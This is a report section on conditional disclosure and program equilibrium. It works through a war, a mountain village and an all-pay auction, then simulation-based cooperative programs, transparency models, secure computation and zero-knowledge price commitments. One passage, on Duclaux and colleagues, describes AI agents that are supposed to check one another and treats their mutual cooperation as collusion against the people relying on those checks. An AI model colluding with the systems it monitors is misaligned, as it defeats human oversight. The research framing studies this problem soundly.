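Conditional disclosure demands a lot of the agents that use it, and it is unnecessary if players would prove their types anyway. In the trade example they would, as long as they could count on an even split. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore looked for games in which players can prove their types but choose not to. The workshop version of their paper has three such games, a war, a fight on a mountain and an auction. The version published in 2023 keeps only the war, which is the strongest example.

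### War with a weak point

Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and the war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Country 1 thinks the army is strong with probability 0.3. (DiGiovanni and Clifton state the game in letters, and these numbers are only an illustration.)

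Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why such wars happen. Fighting harms both sides, so both would have preferred to agree on the same result without a war. If country 2 is strong, fighting is worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to country 1, so any split that gives country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war. If it is weak, the same is true of any split that gives it between 0.2 and 0.4. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. He considers a third reason, that some issues can't be divided, logically possible but less compelling.

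Here the two ranges of acceptable shares do not overlap, and country 1 can't tell which one applies. It can't find out by asking, because a weak country would claim to be strong.

It has two sensible offers. If it offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

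Country 1 therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), the source of this part of the game, show that the low offer is better whenever the probability of a strong opponent is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the strong and the weak army's chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war. With these numbers the threshold is 2/3.

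Slantchev and Tarar were answering an objection by Fey and Ramsay that the rules of such games produce the war artificially. Once country 2 refuses 0.2, country 1 knows that it faces a strong army, so it would rather offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 than fight for 0.2. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this objection depends on there being only two types. With three possible strengths, country 1 may still be optimistic after a refusal and make a second offer that the strongest type also rejects. They also show that if country 1 could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never concede anything.

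Now suppose country 2 can invite inspectors to verify its strength, but the inspectors will also see its weak point, which is in one of two places. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. If the attack hits the weak point, country 1 gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.15; otherwise, country 1 loses 0.2. Country 1 would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it attacks only if it knows where the weak point is. The table gives country 2's payoffs.

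| Country 2's army | Refuses inspection | Admits inspectors unconditionally | Admits them on a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6, from war | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

If a strong country 2 allows an unconditional inspection, country 1 offers it 0.6 and then attacks its weak point, leaving it with 0.45. Country 2 can get 0.6 by refusing inspection and fighting, whatever country 1 infers from the refusal. A strong country 2 therefore never admits inspectors in equilibrium, and the risk of war remains. The weak point creates the same kind of cycle as the shopkeeper's north and south, because a country vulnerable at one location wants others to think it is vulnerable at the other.

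The last column shows DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to not attacking the weak point. War no longer occurs, because this deals with both of Fearon's main obstacles. The inspection reveals how strong country 2 is, and the commitment stops country 1 from exploiting what it learns.

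But country 1 does worse under this particular promise, averaging 0.58 instead of 0.62, because it keeps 0.3 against a strong country and 0.7 against a weak one. The promise is still part of an equilibrium because country 2's device responds to any other offer with war, and fighting both types would give country 1 only 0.48 on average. Without that threat, country 1 would go back to the low offer, since a weak country gains nothing by fighting over a share of 0.2.

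Other divisions make both countries better off. War destroys 0.2 in three cases out of ten, so preventing it saves 0.06 on average. If country 1 promises 0.65 to a strong country 2 and 0.25 to a weak one, each type of country 2 gains 0.05, and country 1 averages 0.63. Any premium below 0.06 over what country 2 could get by fighting also makes both countries better off.

Binding commitments without proof cannot secure peace here. A plan that always avoids war would have to give both types the same average share, or the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. A strong country can secure at least 0.525, even if country 1 punishes it by fighting and guessing at the weak point, so the plan would have to give both types at least that much. Country 1 would then get at most 0.475, less than the 0.48 it can secure by going to war.

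Letting a strong country prove its strength without revealing its weak point would help, but it would not guarantee peace. The country would be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, because proof brings an offer of 0.6, exactly what it would get from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that it would prefer to disclose, but there is also an equilibrium in which it stays silent and fights, alongside the peaceful one in which it discloses. The buyer with value 2 was also indifferent when the seller named the price. Promising the strong country a premium, however small, would give it a reason to disclose.

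### A village on a mountain

In the second game, a player can prove as much or as little as it likes, but disclosure can still be incomplete. DiGiovanni and Clifton based the game on Giorgio Martini's work about disclosing several facts at once.

A village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square mountain with sides of length 1. Its warriors are camped at a point (x, y) on the mountain, and the attackers consider every point equally likely. Let m be the smaller of x and y, the distance from the camp to the nearest part of the village. Warriors who camp higher up are tougher, so m also measures their strength.

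The attackers propose a division of a territory worth 1. If the village refuses, they drop paratroopers at a place of their choice. They want to land close to the warriors, while the village wants them to land far from its houses. With a cost of 0.1 to each side, a fight gives

- the village: d + m − 0.1, where d is the distance from the landing place to the nearer part of the village;
- the attackers: 1 − 2m − 0.1, minus the squared distance between the landing place and the camp.

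If the village proves where its warriors are, the paratroopers land there, so d equals m and a fight is worth 2m − 0.1 to the village. The attackers offer it exactly that share, unless its strength is above 0.55, in which case the share would exceed the whole territory and the two sides fight. If the village says nothing, the attackers do best to land at the average position of all silent camps, (t, t). A silent village then gets t + m − 0.1 from a fight, so it prefers to disclose only if m is greater than t.

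The silent camps are therefore those with m up to t, which form an L-shaped strip along the two edges. The average of x over this strip, and likewise of y, is

(1 + t − t²) / (2(2 − t)).

Setting this equal to t gives t² − 3t + 1 = 0, so t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The strip covers about 62 per cent of the mountain, and every village with a camp in the strip stays silent.

If the camps lay along a single line, disclosure would have continued as it did with the used machines, because the average of a silent group is below its highest member. On the mountain, silent camps along the left edge raise the average of y and those along the bottom raise the average of x, so the average position is the inner corner of the L, which is as far from the village as any silent camp. No silent village would gain by disclosing its camp and drawing the paratroopers there instead. Proving only that the camp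 is in some region doesn't help either if the attackers respond by assuming the worst position in that region.

Suppose the warriors are at (0.3, 0.7). The village expects 0.58 if it stays silent and fights, but would get only 0.5 if it proved where the warriors are. The attackers expect 0.19 from the fight. Both sides would be better off if the village took 0.65 of the territory and the attackers 0.35, but the attackers don't know that this is the right offer.

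With conditional disclosure, the village can prove its position to attackers who have bound themselves to leave it a share of m + 0.35. Every village that would have stayed silent gains about 0.07 compared with fighting. The attackers' average payoff from these villages rises from 0.39 to 0.47. Proof is necessary because a village with weaker warriors would otherwise claim to have stronger ones.

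DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium needs a small correction. In it, the attackers demand the entire territory from a silent village, which always refuses. A demand of about 0.65 gives the attackers a slightly higher payoff, because the weakest villages accept it. Once the villages allow for this, the threshold for disclosure rises to about 0.41. Villages with a strength below about 0.04 accept the demand, and those between about 0.04 and 0.41 still stay silent and fight.

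This game is also weaker evidence for conditional disclosure than the war is. Every village wants to pass for a stronger one, so there is no cycle, and full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the attackers assumed that a silent village had its warriors at the bottom left corner, they would land there, so no village would do better by staying silent than by proving its position. DiGiovanni and Clifton claim only that an inefficient equilibrium exists. Games with conditional devices can also have inefficient equilibria, such as one where both traders refuse every deal.

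### An auction in which losers pay

Firms often compete by spending money they can't get back if they lose. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, give promotional campaigns, procurement and research as examples. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an *all-pay auction* from their work. Two firms bid at the same time, the higher bidder wins, and both pay what they bid. Each firm's value for the prize is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

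Without disclosure, there is an equilibrium in which a firm with value s bids s²/2. If its rival bids this way, a firm that bids as if its value were r wins with probability r and expects

s × r − r²/2,

which is largest at r = s. Its expected gain is then also s²/2. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, the bids are 0.32 and 0.125. The first firm gains 0.48 and the second loses its 0.125.

Kovenock and colleagues find that a firm deciding on its own does worse by sharing its value, whatever the other firm does. For example, if a firm with value 0.8 proves its value while its rival stays silent, its expected payoff in equilibrium is 0.8 × e^(−1/0.8), or about 0.23, instead of 0.32.

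According to Kovenock and colleagues, firms can agree to share their values, and this lowers their expected spending. But with uniform values it doesn't raise their average gains. Two firms that know each other's values to be 0.8 and 0.5 bid at random between 0 and 0.5. The stronger firm gains 0.3 on average and the weaker one nothing. Averaged over all possible rivals, a firm with value s gets s²/2, the same as without sharing. Some of the saving in bids is lost because the firm with the lower value sometimes wins.

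The firms can do better only if they commit to their bids as well as share their values. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's plan, each firm proves its value only to a rival committed to the same plan. The firm with the higher value then bids a token amount, such as 0.01, and the other bids nothing. A firm that submits a different device gets no proof and faces a bid too high to be worth beating.

| Arrangement | Bids at values 0.8 and 0.5 | Gains at these values | Joint gain, averaged over all values |
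|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.32 and 0.125 | 0.48 and −0.125 | 1/3 |
| Both disclose, bids left open | random, up to 0.5 | 0.3 and 0 on average | 1/3 |
| Both bid nothing, a coin decides | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.25 on average | 1/2 |
| Conditional disclosure, token bid | 0.01 and 0 | 0.79 and 0 | almost 2/3 |

The third arrangement requires the firms to bind their bids but not to prove anything. It is also the only strictly efficient one in the table, because a token bid could always be a little smaller. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this but argue that the firms may still prefer the token bid, since it produces a larger joint gain.

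When firms cannot prove their values, the largest possible average joint gain is 1/2. As with the buyer's information rent, an honest firm's gain can rise with its value only at a rate equal to its chance of winning, and that chance must not fall as the value rises. With uniform values, a firm's average gain is therefore at most half its average chance of winning. The two firms' average chances add up to at most 1, so their average gains add up to at most 1/2.

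Firms that already know their values would disagree about which plan to use. A firm with value 0.8 expects 0.63 from the token bid and 0.4 from the coin, but a firm with value 0.3 expects about 0.09 from the token bid and 0.15 from the coin. These figures also leave out anyone who receives the bids or benefits from what they pay for. If the bids are research spending, an agreement to spend almost nothing may be efficient for the two firms but harmful to everyone else.

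### When unconditional proof is enough

DiGiovanni and Clifton summarize the possibilities by comparing four cases. In each, the players can bind their actions with devices. The cases differ in whether the players can make disclosure conditional and whether they can prove part of their type or only all of it. The comparison lists conditions that suffice for an outcome to be possible in equilibrium.

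| Disclosure | Players can prove only their full type | Players can also prove part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Feasible and interim individually rational | The same |
| Unconditional | The same, and either everyone discloses fully or the plan is incentive compatible | The same, and either everyone discloses fully or the plan is incentive compatible for what remains secret |

The bottom right entry relies on the paper's Proposition 2, which covers the case where players first disclose whatever they choose and then submit devices that can bind their actions but not disclose anything further. After the disclosures, everyone updates their beliefs to cover only the types that remain possible. In this case, a payoff is attainable exactly when it is feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible in the remaining game. This follows from applying Forges's theorem to that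 game.

In the war, an inspection limited to military strength would leave only the location of the weak point secret. The peaceful plan doesn't use the location, so country 2 has no reason to lie about it, and the plan passes the test. On the mountain, the silent villages still hide how strong they are. A stronger village needs a larger share to keep it from fighting, so a weak village would claim to be strong, and the plan fails the test.

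Disclosure can also make participation harder to secure. While the buyer with value 10 thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 8, she would agree to pay 11 if it is 0 and 8 if it is 8. She would no longer agree once the seller has proved that the cost is 0. With conditional disclosure, she has to commit before she learns the cost. Unconditional proof can therefore rule out some plans even when everyone discloses everything.

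DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for partial disclosure to make the efficient outcomes of the remaining game incentive compatible. In *From Design to Disclosure*, some equilibria of voluntary disclosure leave the informed party worse off than if it had no evidence to show, which suggests that a general answer may be hard to find.

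## 2022 to 2026: programs that carry out conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that avoids the exact matching their theorem relies on by testing what the other program does. It extends a much shorter program that Caspar Oesterheld wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A program that copies a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the following:

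*With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.*

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. The first copy usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a one in ten chance of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain ends after ten programs on average. If ε were 0, the chain would never end. The last program cooperates, so the one that simulated it does too, and so on back to the start. Two copies therefore always cooperate.

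The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both refuse, and 3 for a lone refuser and 0 for the other. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that cooperates with probability p gets

1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε)

on average. As long as ε is below ½, this is largest at p = 1, where it equals 2. A program that always refuses gets only 1.2 when ε is 0.1. Two copies are therefore an exact program equilibrium.

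The program simulates the other program rather than comparing texts, so both sides still cooperate if someone rewrites one of them with an extra space or in another programming language. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's last move. The paper turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way.

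One drawback is that the program also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could gain by defecting against them. The podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026) discusses how to avoid this.

A program can also use proofs to decide whether to reward another program's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that cooperates only if it can find a proof, below a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of such a program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though the reasoning looks circular. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that in practice it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas simulating it only requires running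 it.

### Two kinds of call

A program can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without any information about the other player. In the trade example, however, the buyer's program can't pay the agreed price until it has proof of the seller's cost, and the seller's program normally provides that proof only after checking the buyer's program. The buyer's program therefore can't end a chain of simulations just by carrying out the deal.

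In the trade example, suppose the seller chooses whether to deliver the object and, at the same time, the buyer either refuses or sets the price she will pay on delivery. The target outcome is the halfway plan.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs call each other in two ways. An *action call* returns what the called program's owner will do. A *disclosure call* returns, for each other player, whether that owner will prove their type to that player. The calls that decide the real game are at level 1, the calls they make are at level 2, and so on. A shared signal provides one random number between 0 and 1 for each level, and every call can read the numbers for its own level and the next. A number is low if it is below ε.

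A disclosure call works as follows:

- If its own level's number is low, it discloses to everyone at once.
- Otherwise, it makes the disclosure and action calls of every other program. If they all disclose and carry out the target outcome, it discloses to everyone.
- If they don't, it discloses only to players who disclose to its owner, and only if they are carrying out a punishment or the next level's number is low.

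The last rule allows several players to share their types while they punish someone. An action call works as follows:

- If the next level's number is low, it makes a *cut-off* disclosure call to every other program, which stops as soon as that program tries to call another. If they all disclose anyway, it carries out the target outcome. Otherwise, it punishes.
- If the next level's number is not low, it makes full disclosure calls, and punishes unless everyone discloses.
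- If everyone does disclose, it carries out the target outcome at once when its own number is low. When its own number is not low, it first makes the others' action calls, and punishes if any of them departs from the target.

Suppose a buyer with value 10 and a seller with cost 0 both submit this program, ε is 0.1, and the first four numbers are 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.08. The table is easiest to read from the bottom, because each level depends on the ones below it.

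| Level | Number | Disclosure call | Action call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | not needed | level 2 discloses and follows the plan, so trade at 5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | level 3 discloses and follows the plan, so disclose | the cut-off call to level 3 discloses, so trade at 5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | low, so disclose at once | the cut-off call to level 4 discloses, so trade at 5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | low, so disclose at once | not needed |

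Both traders' calls give the same results because they read the same numbers. At level 3, the action call can return the price of 5 only because the call below it has already disclosed the other side's figure. A low number at level 3 would not have been enough to end this run, because level 2's disclosure call also needs an action from level 3, and computing that action would have required further simulation if the number at level 4 had been high.

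The cut-off calls make the program less tolerant than Oesterheld's. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it punishes some players who would have cooperated, though with low probability. But it always punishes one natural kind of counterpart, a cautious program that discloses only after it has simulated the other side and seen it disclose and follow the plan. Every chain of simulations ends in a cut-off call, in which the cautious program has no time to check anything and so discloses nothing. The resulting punishment passes back up the chain. Oesterheld's program would cooperate with the equivalent program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its chains end in cooperation.

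### Why the numbers are shared and the levels hidden

If every call drew its own random number, the programs might never halt. Cooper and colleagues show this for a simple extension of Oesterheld's program to three players, in which each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε. When ε is below ½, simulations multiply faster than they end, and the chance that they ever stop is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 11 per cent when ε is 0.1. The disclosure program has the same problem with only two players, because most of its calls make two more calls. If the calls share random numbers, all those at the same level can stop together, however many there are.

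The signal doesn't reveal the level, because the numbers have the same distribution at every level. If a program could detect that it was at level 2, it could follow the plan there, where the other program is checking it, and break the plan at level 1, where the action counts.

The signal has to track how deeply the calls are nested to give each level its own number. A natural source of randomness is enough for joint lotteries, but it can't track depth. The players would need a shared computing environment that can, and they would have to trust it to keep the levels hidden.

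### A buyer who takes the secret and does not pay

Suppose the buyer with value 10 submits a program that always proves her value, requests the seller's cost, and pays nothing on delivery. The seller still uses the agreed program, with ε = 0.1.

With probability 0.81, neither of the first two numbers is low. In that case the seller's program receives the buyer's proof and simulates her action. The simulation shows that she would not pay the agreed price, so the program does not deliver. If either number is low, the program delivers without checking her action. She gets the object for nothing 19 per cent of the time, which is worth 1.9 to her on average. The agreed program would have given her 3, so she is worse off if she cheats.

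The buyer also learns the seller's cost 19 per cent of the time, because his disclosure call at level 2 proves it to her if the number at level 2 or level 3 is low. She can learn it even when he refuses to deliver. If knowing his cost would help her in later deals, her payoff in this game understates what she gains from the attempt.

A subtler program does better. Suppose it follows the plan except when its own level's number is low, and then pays nothing. A low number at level 1 means that the seller delivers without checking her action. He simulates her action at level 2 only when the number there is not low, and in that case the simulation pays the agreed price. The seller's program never catches her, and she averages

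0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

With ε at 0.01 she would average 3.07. Two copies of the agreed program are therefore not an exact equilibrium.

DiGiovanni and Clifton put a limit on such gains in their Theorem 2. The target outcome must be feasible and interim individually rational, and the deviating program must halt whenever the programs it calls halt. If everyone else uses the disclosure program, a player who switches to another program can then gain at most

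ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. This is about 23 per cent of ū when ε is 0.1 and 2 per cent when ε is 0.01. The number of players makes no difference.

The proof in DiGiovanni and Clifton's workshop version starts from the probability that neither of the first two numbers is low, (1 − ε)². In that case, the other players punish any deviation they find. Otherwise, the deviator gets at most ū. An earlier line of the proof gives a tighter limit on the gain from deviating, [1 − (1 − ε)²] times the difference between ū and the player's payoff from the plan. In the trade example, ū is 10, so when ε is 0.1 the limit on the buyer's gain is 2.3 by the theorem and 1.33 by the tighter formula. The subtle program gains 0.7.

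### What a smaller ε costs

A smaller ε leaves less to gain from cheating but makes the programs run longer. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the programs halt with probability 1, but they don't estimate running times, so the figures here were worked out for this report.

Two copies are certain to halt once two successive levels have low numbers. This takes 1/ε + 1/ε² levels on average.

| ε | Most a deviator can gain, as a share of ū | Average levels until two low numbers in a row | Calls needed if the programs reuse results |
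|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 110 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10,100 | about 40,400 |

Some runs end sooner because an action call at level 1 stops immediately if the number at level 2 is low. For small ε, halving the possible gain makes the chain about four times as long.

Without reuse, the number of calls is a much bigger problem than the number of levels. As long as no number is low, each call makes two more, so the calls double at every level. If none of the first 40 numbers is low, each trader's action call at level 1 sets off more than a trillion others. The chance of this is 1.5 per cent when ε is 0.1 and 67 per cent when ε is 0.01. The average number of calls is infinite for any ε below ½, because the calls double at each level while the chance of getting that far falls by less than half. With more players, the calls grow even faster, since each call may have to make two calls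 to every other program.

Nearly all these calls are duplicates, because two traders make only four different calls at each level, an action call and a disclosure call for each side. A system that stored and reused each result would need about four calls per level, as in the last column of the table. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for their own simulation-based programs. The expected running time is infinite without stored results when at least two of the programs have an ε below ½. Storing results makes it finite and limits its growth to a power of 1/ε, provided that each program's own rule for choosing an action is fast enough.

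Their theorem doesn't cover the disclosure program, but that program duplicates work in the same way, so reuse should help there too. The store would have to sort results by level without letting the programs see which level they are on. It would also have to handle a deviating program that uses private random numbers, which may give a different answer to each call. The proof that the programs halt against a deviator is also more demanding, because it relies on getting three low numbers in a row. This takes 1,110 levels on average when ε is 0.1 and about a million when it is 0.01.

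Even 40,000 calls would take a lot of computation if each one ran a large neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to implement their program with machine learning. They think learned strategies could replace the parts of the code that choose an action, an approach Hutter took in 2021 for programs like Oesterheld's.

### What a single simulation can miss

The disclosure program checks one simulated action and assumes that the real one will be the same. A game from Cooper and colleagues shows the danger of this assumption. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles, and player 2 can be fair and return $4 of the $6, or keep everything. The fair choice leaves player 1 with $4 and player 2 with $2, so both do better than if player 1 had kept the $3.

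Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulated choice is fair. Player 2 submits a program that is greedy a quarter of the time, so player 1 sends the money three quarters of the time. The real choice is independent of the simulated one, so player 2 gets $6 from a quarter of these transfers and $2 from the rest, an average of $3 per transfer. Overall, player 2 averages $2.25, more than the $2 from being fair every time.

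Player 1 can prevent this by simulating player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if the program is fair both times. The same greedy program would then receive the money 9 times in 16 and earn about $1.69 on average. Cooper and colleagues show that always being fair is then player 2's best choice.

The single check appears to leave a gap in Theorem 2. According to Cooper and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that programs can directly observe how likely other programs are to choose each action. They could then detect a program that is greedy at random. But a program can also base its choice on the shared numbers. Suppose player 2's program is greedy whenever the number for its own level is above ¾. The real choice depends on the number at level 1 and the simulated choice on the number at level 2, so player 2 again averages at least $2.25,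 however small ε is. (This argument is again the reference's own.) When ε is 0.01, the theorem would limit the gain to about $0.12. That limit therefore seems to hold only if the other program can also see how player 2's program uses the shared numbers.

Cooper and colleagues' own solution is to have each program respond to many earlier moves instead of one. Their programs all receive the same endless sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. If the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and ε is 0.1, the count is two. The program reconstructs the first round by running every program on the sequence that starts at 0.04, where each makes its opening move without simulating anything. It reconstructs the second by running them all on the sequence that starts at 0.35, where each responds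 to those opening moves. It then chooses its own action based on both rounds.

A simulated program receives a shortened sequence and can't determine how much is missing, so the depth stays hidden without a signal that tracks the nested calls. In effect, the programs play a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and only the last round counts. In the game with the $3, player 1's program could keep the money if player 2 had been greedy in any earlier round. When ε is 0.01, there are 99 earlier rounds on average, so a program that is greedy a quarter of the time would almost always be detected.

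With this shared sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. For a small enough ε, the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than they could secure against the others' harshest punishment. In games with more than two players, a program often needs the longer history to identify who broke the plan first. Player 2's latest refusal to cooperate, for example, could be either cheating or punishment of player 3.

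The result fails if each program has only its own random numbers. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who grabs more gets 14, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program grabs three quarters of the time, in a way that each of the others detects with probability at most ¾, independently of the other. If each hires a lawyer whenever they detect it, they often fail to do so together, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they grab as well, he averages about 10.66. Either way he gets more than 10, so cooperation breaks down. With shared random numbers, the other two would respond at the same time.

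Cooper and colleagues show that a broad class of simulation-based programs cannot solve the pirates' problem without shared randomness. This obstacle does not arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Exactly which outcomes are possible in other games remains an open question. None of these games involves private types, so the folk theorem does not establish that such programs could also handle conditional disclosure.

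### Programs that see only part of each other

All these programs can run or read the other side's actual code. In the model of partial transparency by Duclaux and colleagues, a *transparency map* maps each program the other side might submit to a probability distribution over programs, which the player's own program receives as input. If the distribution always puts probability 1 on the submitted program, transparency is full. If the distribution is the same whatever the other side submits, the player's program receives no information about the other side's, and the player is in effect choosing an action in the ordinary game.

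Suppose, for instance, that a program can tell only which company built its counterpart. An owner could then replace a cooperative program with an uncooperative one from the same company without changing the other program's input. The other program could not punish the switch, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the owner would always gain by making it.

In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a model in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. They don't think more cooperation is always good. In their application, the players are AI agents that are supposed to check one another, and mutual cooperation represents collusion against the people relying on those checks.

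The model is relevant to conditional disclosure because a trader who sees only part of the other side's program may be unable to tell whether it meets the condition for disclosure. However, only part of the code is hidden, and both players know all the payoffs of the underlying game, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trade example, the seller's cost is also private, so the buyer's program would have to account for uncertainty about both that cost and the seller's program.

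## 2022 to 2025: proving a private value without exposing the rest

A seller who lets the buyer's program read his program wants to reveal his rule for trading but not his cost. The programs that carry out conditional disclosure rely on this separation, but DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that real agents may lack it. They also note that a player who shares source code must show that this code will actually govern its behavior.

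If the owner hides the private value in a separate module, the buyer needs to be sure that the module can't override the strategy she has read, and that the number it supplies is the one later proved to her. A hand-written program can keep the strategy and the value separate, but a neural network trained on its owner's past deals might not, because the same parameters could encode both how it bargains and what the deal is worth.

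DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box for agents like these. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's entire code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out which actions and disclosures each agent's commitments require, and report only those to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

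The copies have to be genuine, since an agent could otherwise send in a cooperative imitation of itself. The box must also block every leak. For example, a copy could reveal a cost of 8 by waiting eight seconds before it answers. Allowing only a few messages, such as "1", "5", "9" or "no deal", at a fixed time would close most of these channels. But no box can hide what the outcome reveals. Under the halfway plan, a buyer with value 10 who hears a price of 5 knows the seller's cost is 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the box is not a mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions. Even so, the traders have to trust whoever built it.

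*Secure multi-party computation* uses mathematics instead of the box to let several parties compute a result from inputs they keep secret from one another, and learn only the result. Suppose the seller splits his cost of 8 into two shares, 63 and 45, which add up to 108, and only the last two digits count. The buyer splits her value of 10 into 27 and 83 in the same way. One computer adds 63 and 27 and outputs 90. Another adds 45 and 83 and outputs 28, the last two digits of 128. The two outputs add up to 118, so the sum of the cost and the value is 18 and the halfway price is 9. Neither computer has seen the cost or the value, because a single share could belong to any number. Checking that the value exceeds the cost takes more elaborate steps of the same kind. The inputs stay secret only if the two computers don't pool their shares.

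### A hidden price that the seller cannot change

A seller can also keep the secret on his own computer and send out only proofs about it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) introduces the idea with a story about Goethe, who wanted to learn what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. If the publisher bid at least the minimum, he would get the poem at that minimum price, so he had no reason to bid less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

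Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller commits to a price in a way that hides it from the buyer and prevents him from changing it. The buyer then states her value. If her value is at least the price, the seller reveals the price and they trade. If not, he proves that the price is higher than her value, and she learns nothing more about the price.

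To illustrate their method with very small numbers, suppose prices run from 0 to 15 and the seller commits to 9, which is 1001 in binary. The numbers 2 and 3 are public, and both sides do their arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. For each binary digit, the seller draws a secret exponent, then raises 2 to that power if the digit is 0 or 3 to that power if it is 1.

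| Digit of the price | Secret exponent | Calculation | Number the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3⁵ = 243 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 | 2² = 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 | 13 |
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |

The number 13 stands for a 1 in the first row and a 0 in the third, so the buyer can't work out the digits from what she sees. With numbers this small, the seller could cheat, because he can find both exponents that give 13 and later present the digit as either a 0 or a 1. With very large primes and public numbers drawn at random, nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

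Suppose the buyer states a value of 5. The seller must then prove that his price is at least 6, or 0110 in binary. A price is at least 0110 if, for each 1 in 0110, it has a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where 0110 has a 0. This means that the first or second digit must be 1, and the first or third digit must be 1. The seller's price, 1001, meets both conditions because its first digit is 1. He therefore proves that he knows an exponent of 3 that gives the first or the second number, and one that gives the first or the third, without showing which.

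The basic step is to prove knowledge of a single exponent, such as the 5 in 3⁵ = 13, where each power is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The seller picks a fresh random exponent, say 4, and sends 3⁴ = 12. The buyer replies with a random number, say 2. The seller answers with 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which he can reduce to 3 because the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps. The buyer checks that 3³ and 12 × 13² both leave a remainder of 4. The fresh exponent hides the 5, and a seller who didn't know the 5 could have prepared for only one possible reply. To prove that he knows at least one of two exponents, the seller runs two exchanges at once and chooses how to divide the buyer's random number between them, which lets him fake one answer but not both. Ronald Cramer and colleagues published this technique in 1994.

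Canetti and colleagues prove that the approach works for any rule of trade, including rules for many players. The designer can prove that a hidden rule is incentive compatible and individually rational, and later that the announced outcome follows from it. These guarantees have a tiny chance of failing and depend on nobody having enormous computing power. The simple version above needs so little computation that a smartwatch could run it. It would fail against a quantum computer, though cryptographers have alternatives that should not.

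A variant hides the price even when a sale takes place. The buyer pays either a fixed large amount or nothing, with probabilities set so that the average payment equals the hidden price. With the halfway plan, a buyer with value 10 might pay 10 with probability 0.5 if the cost is 0 and 0.9 if it is 8. If she pays 10, she can infer only that there is about a 64 per cent chance that the cost is 8.

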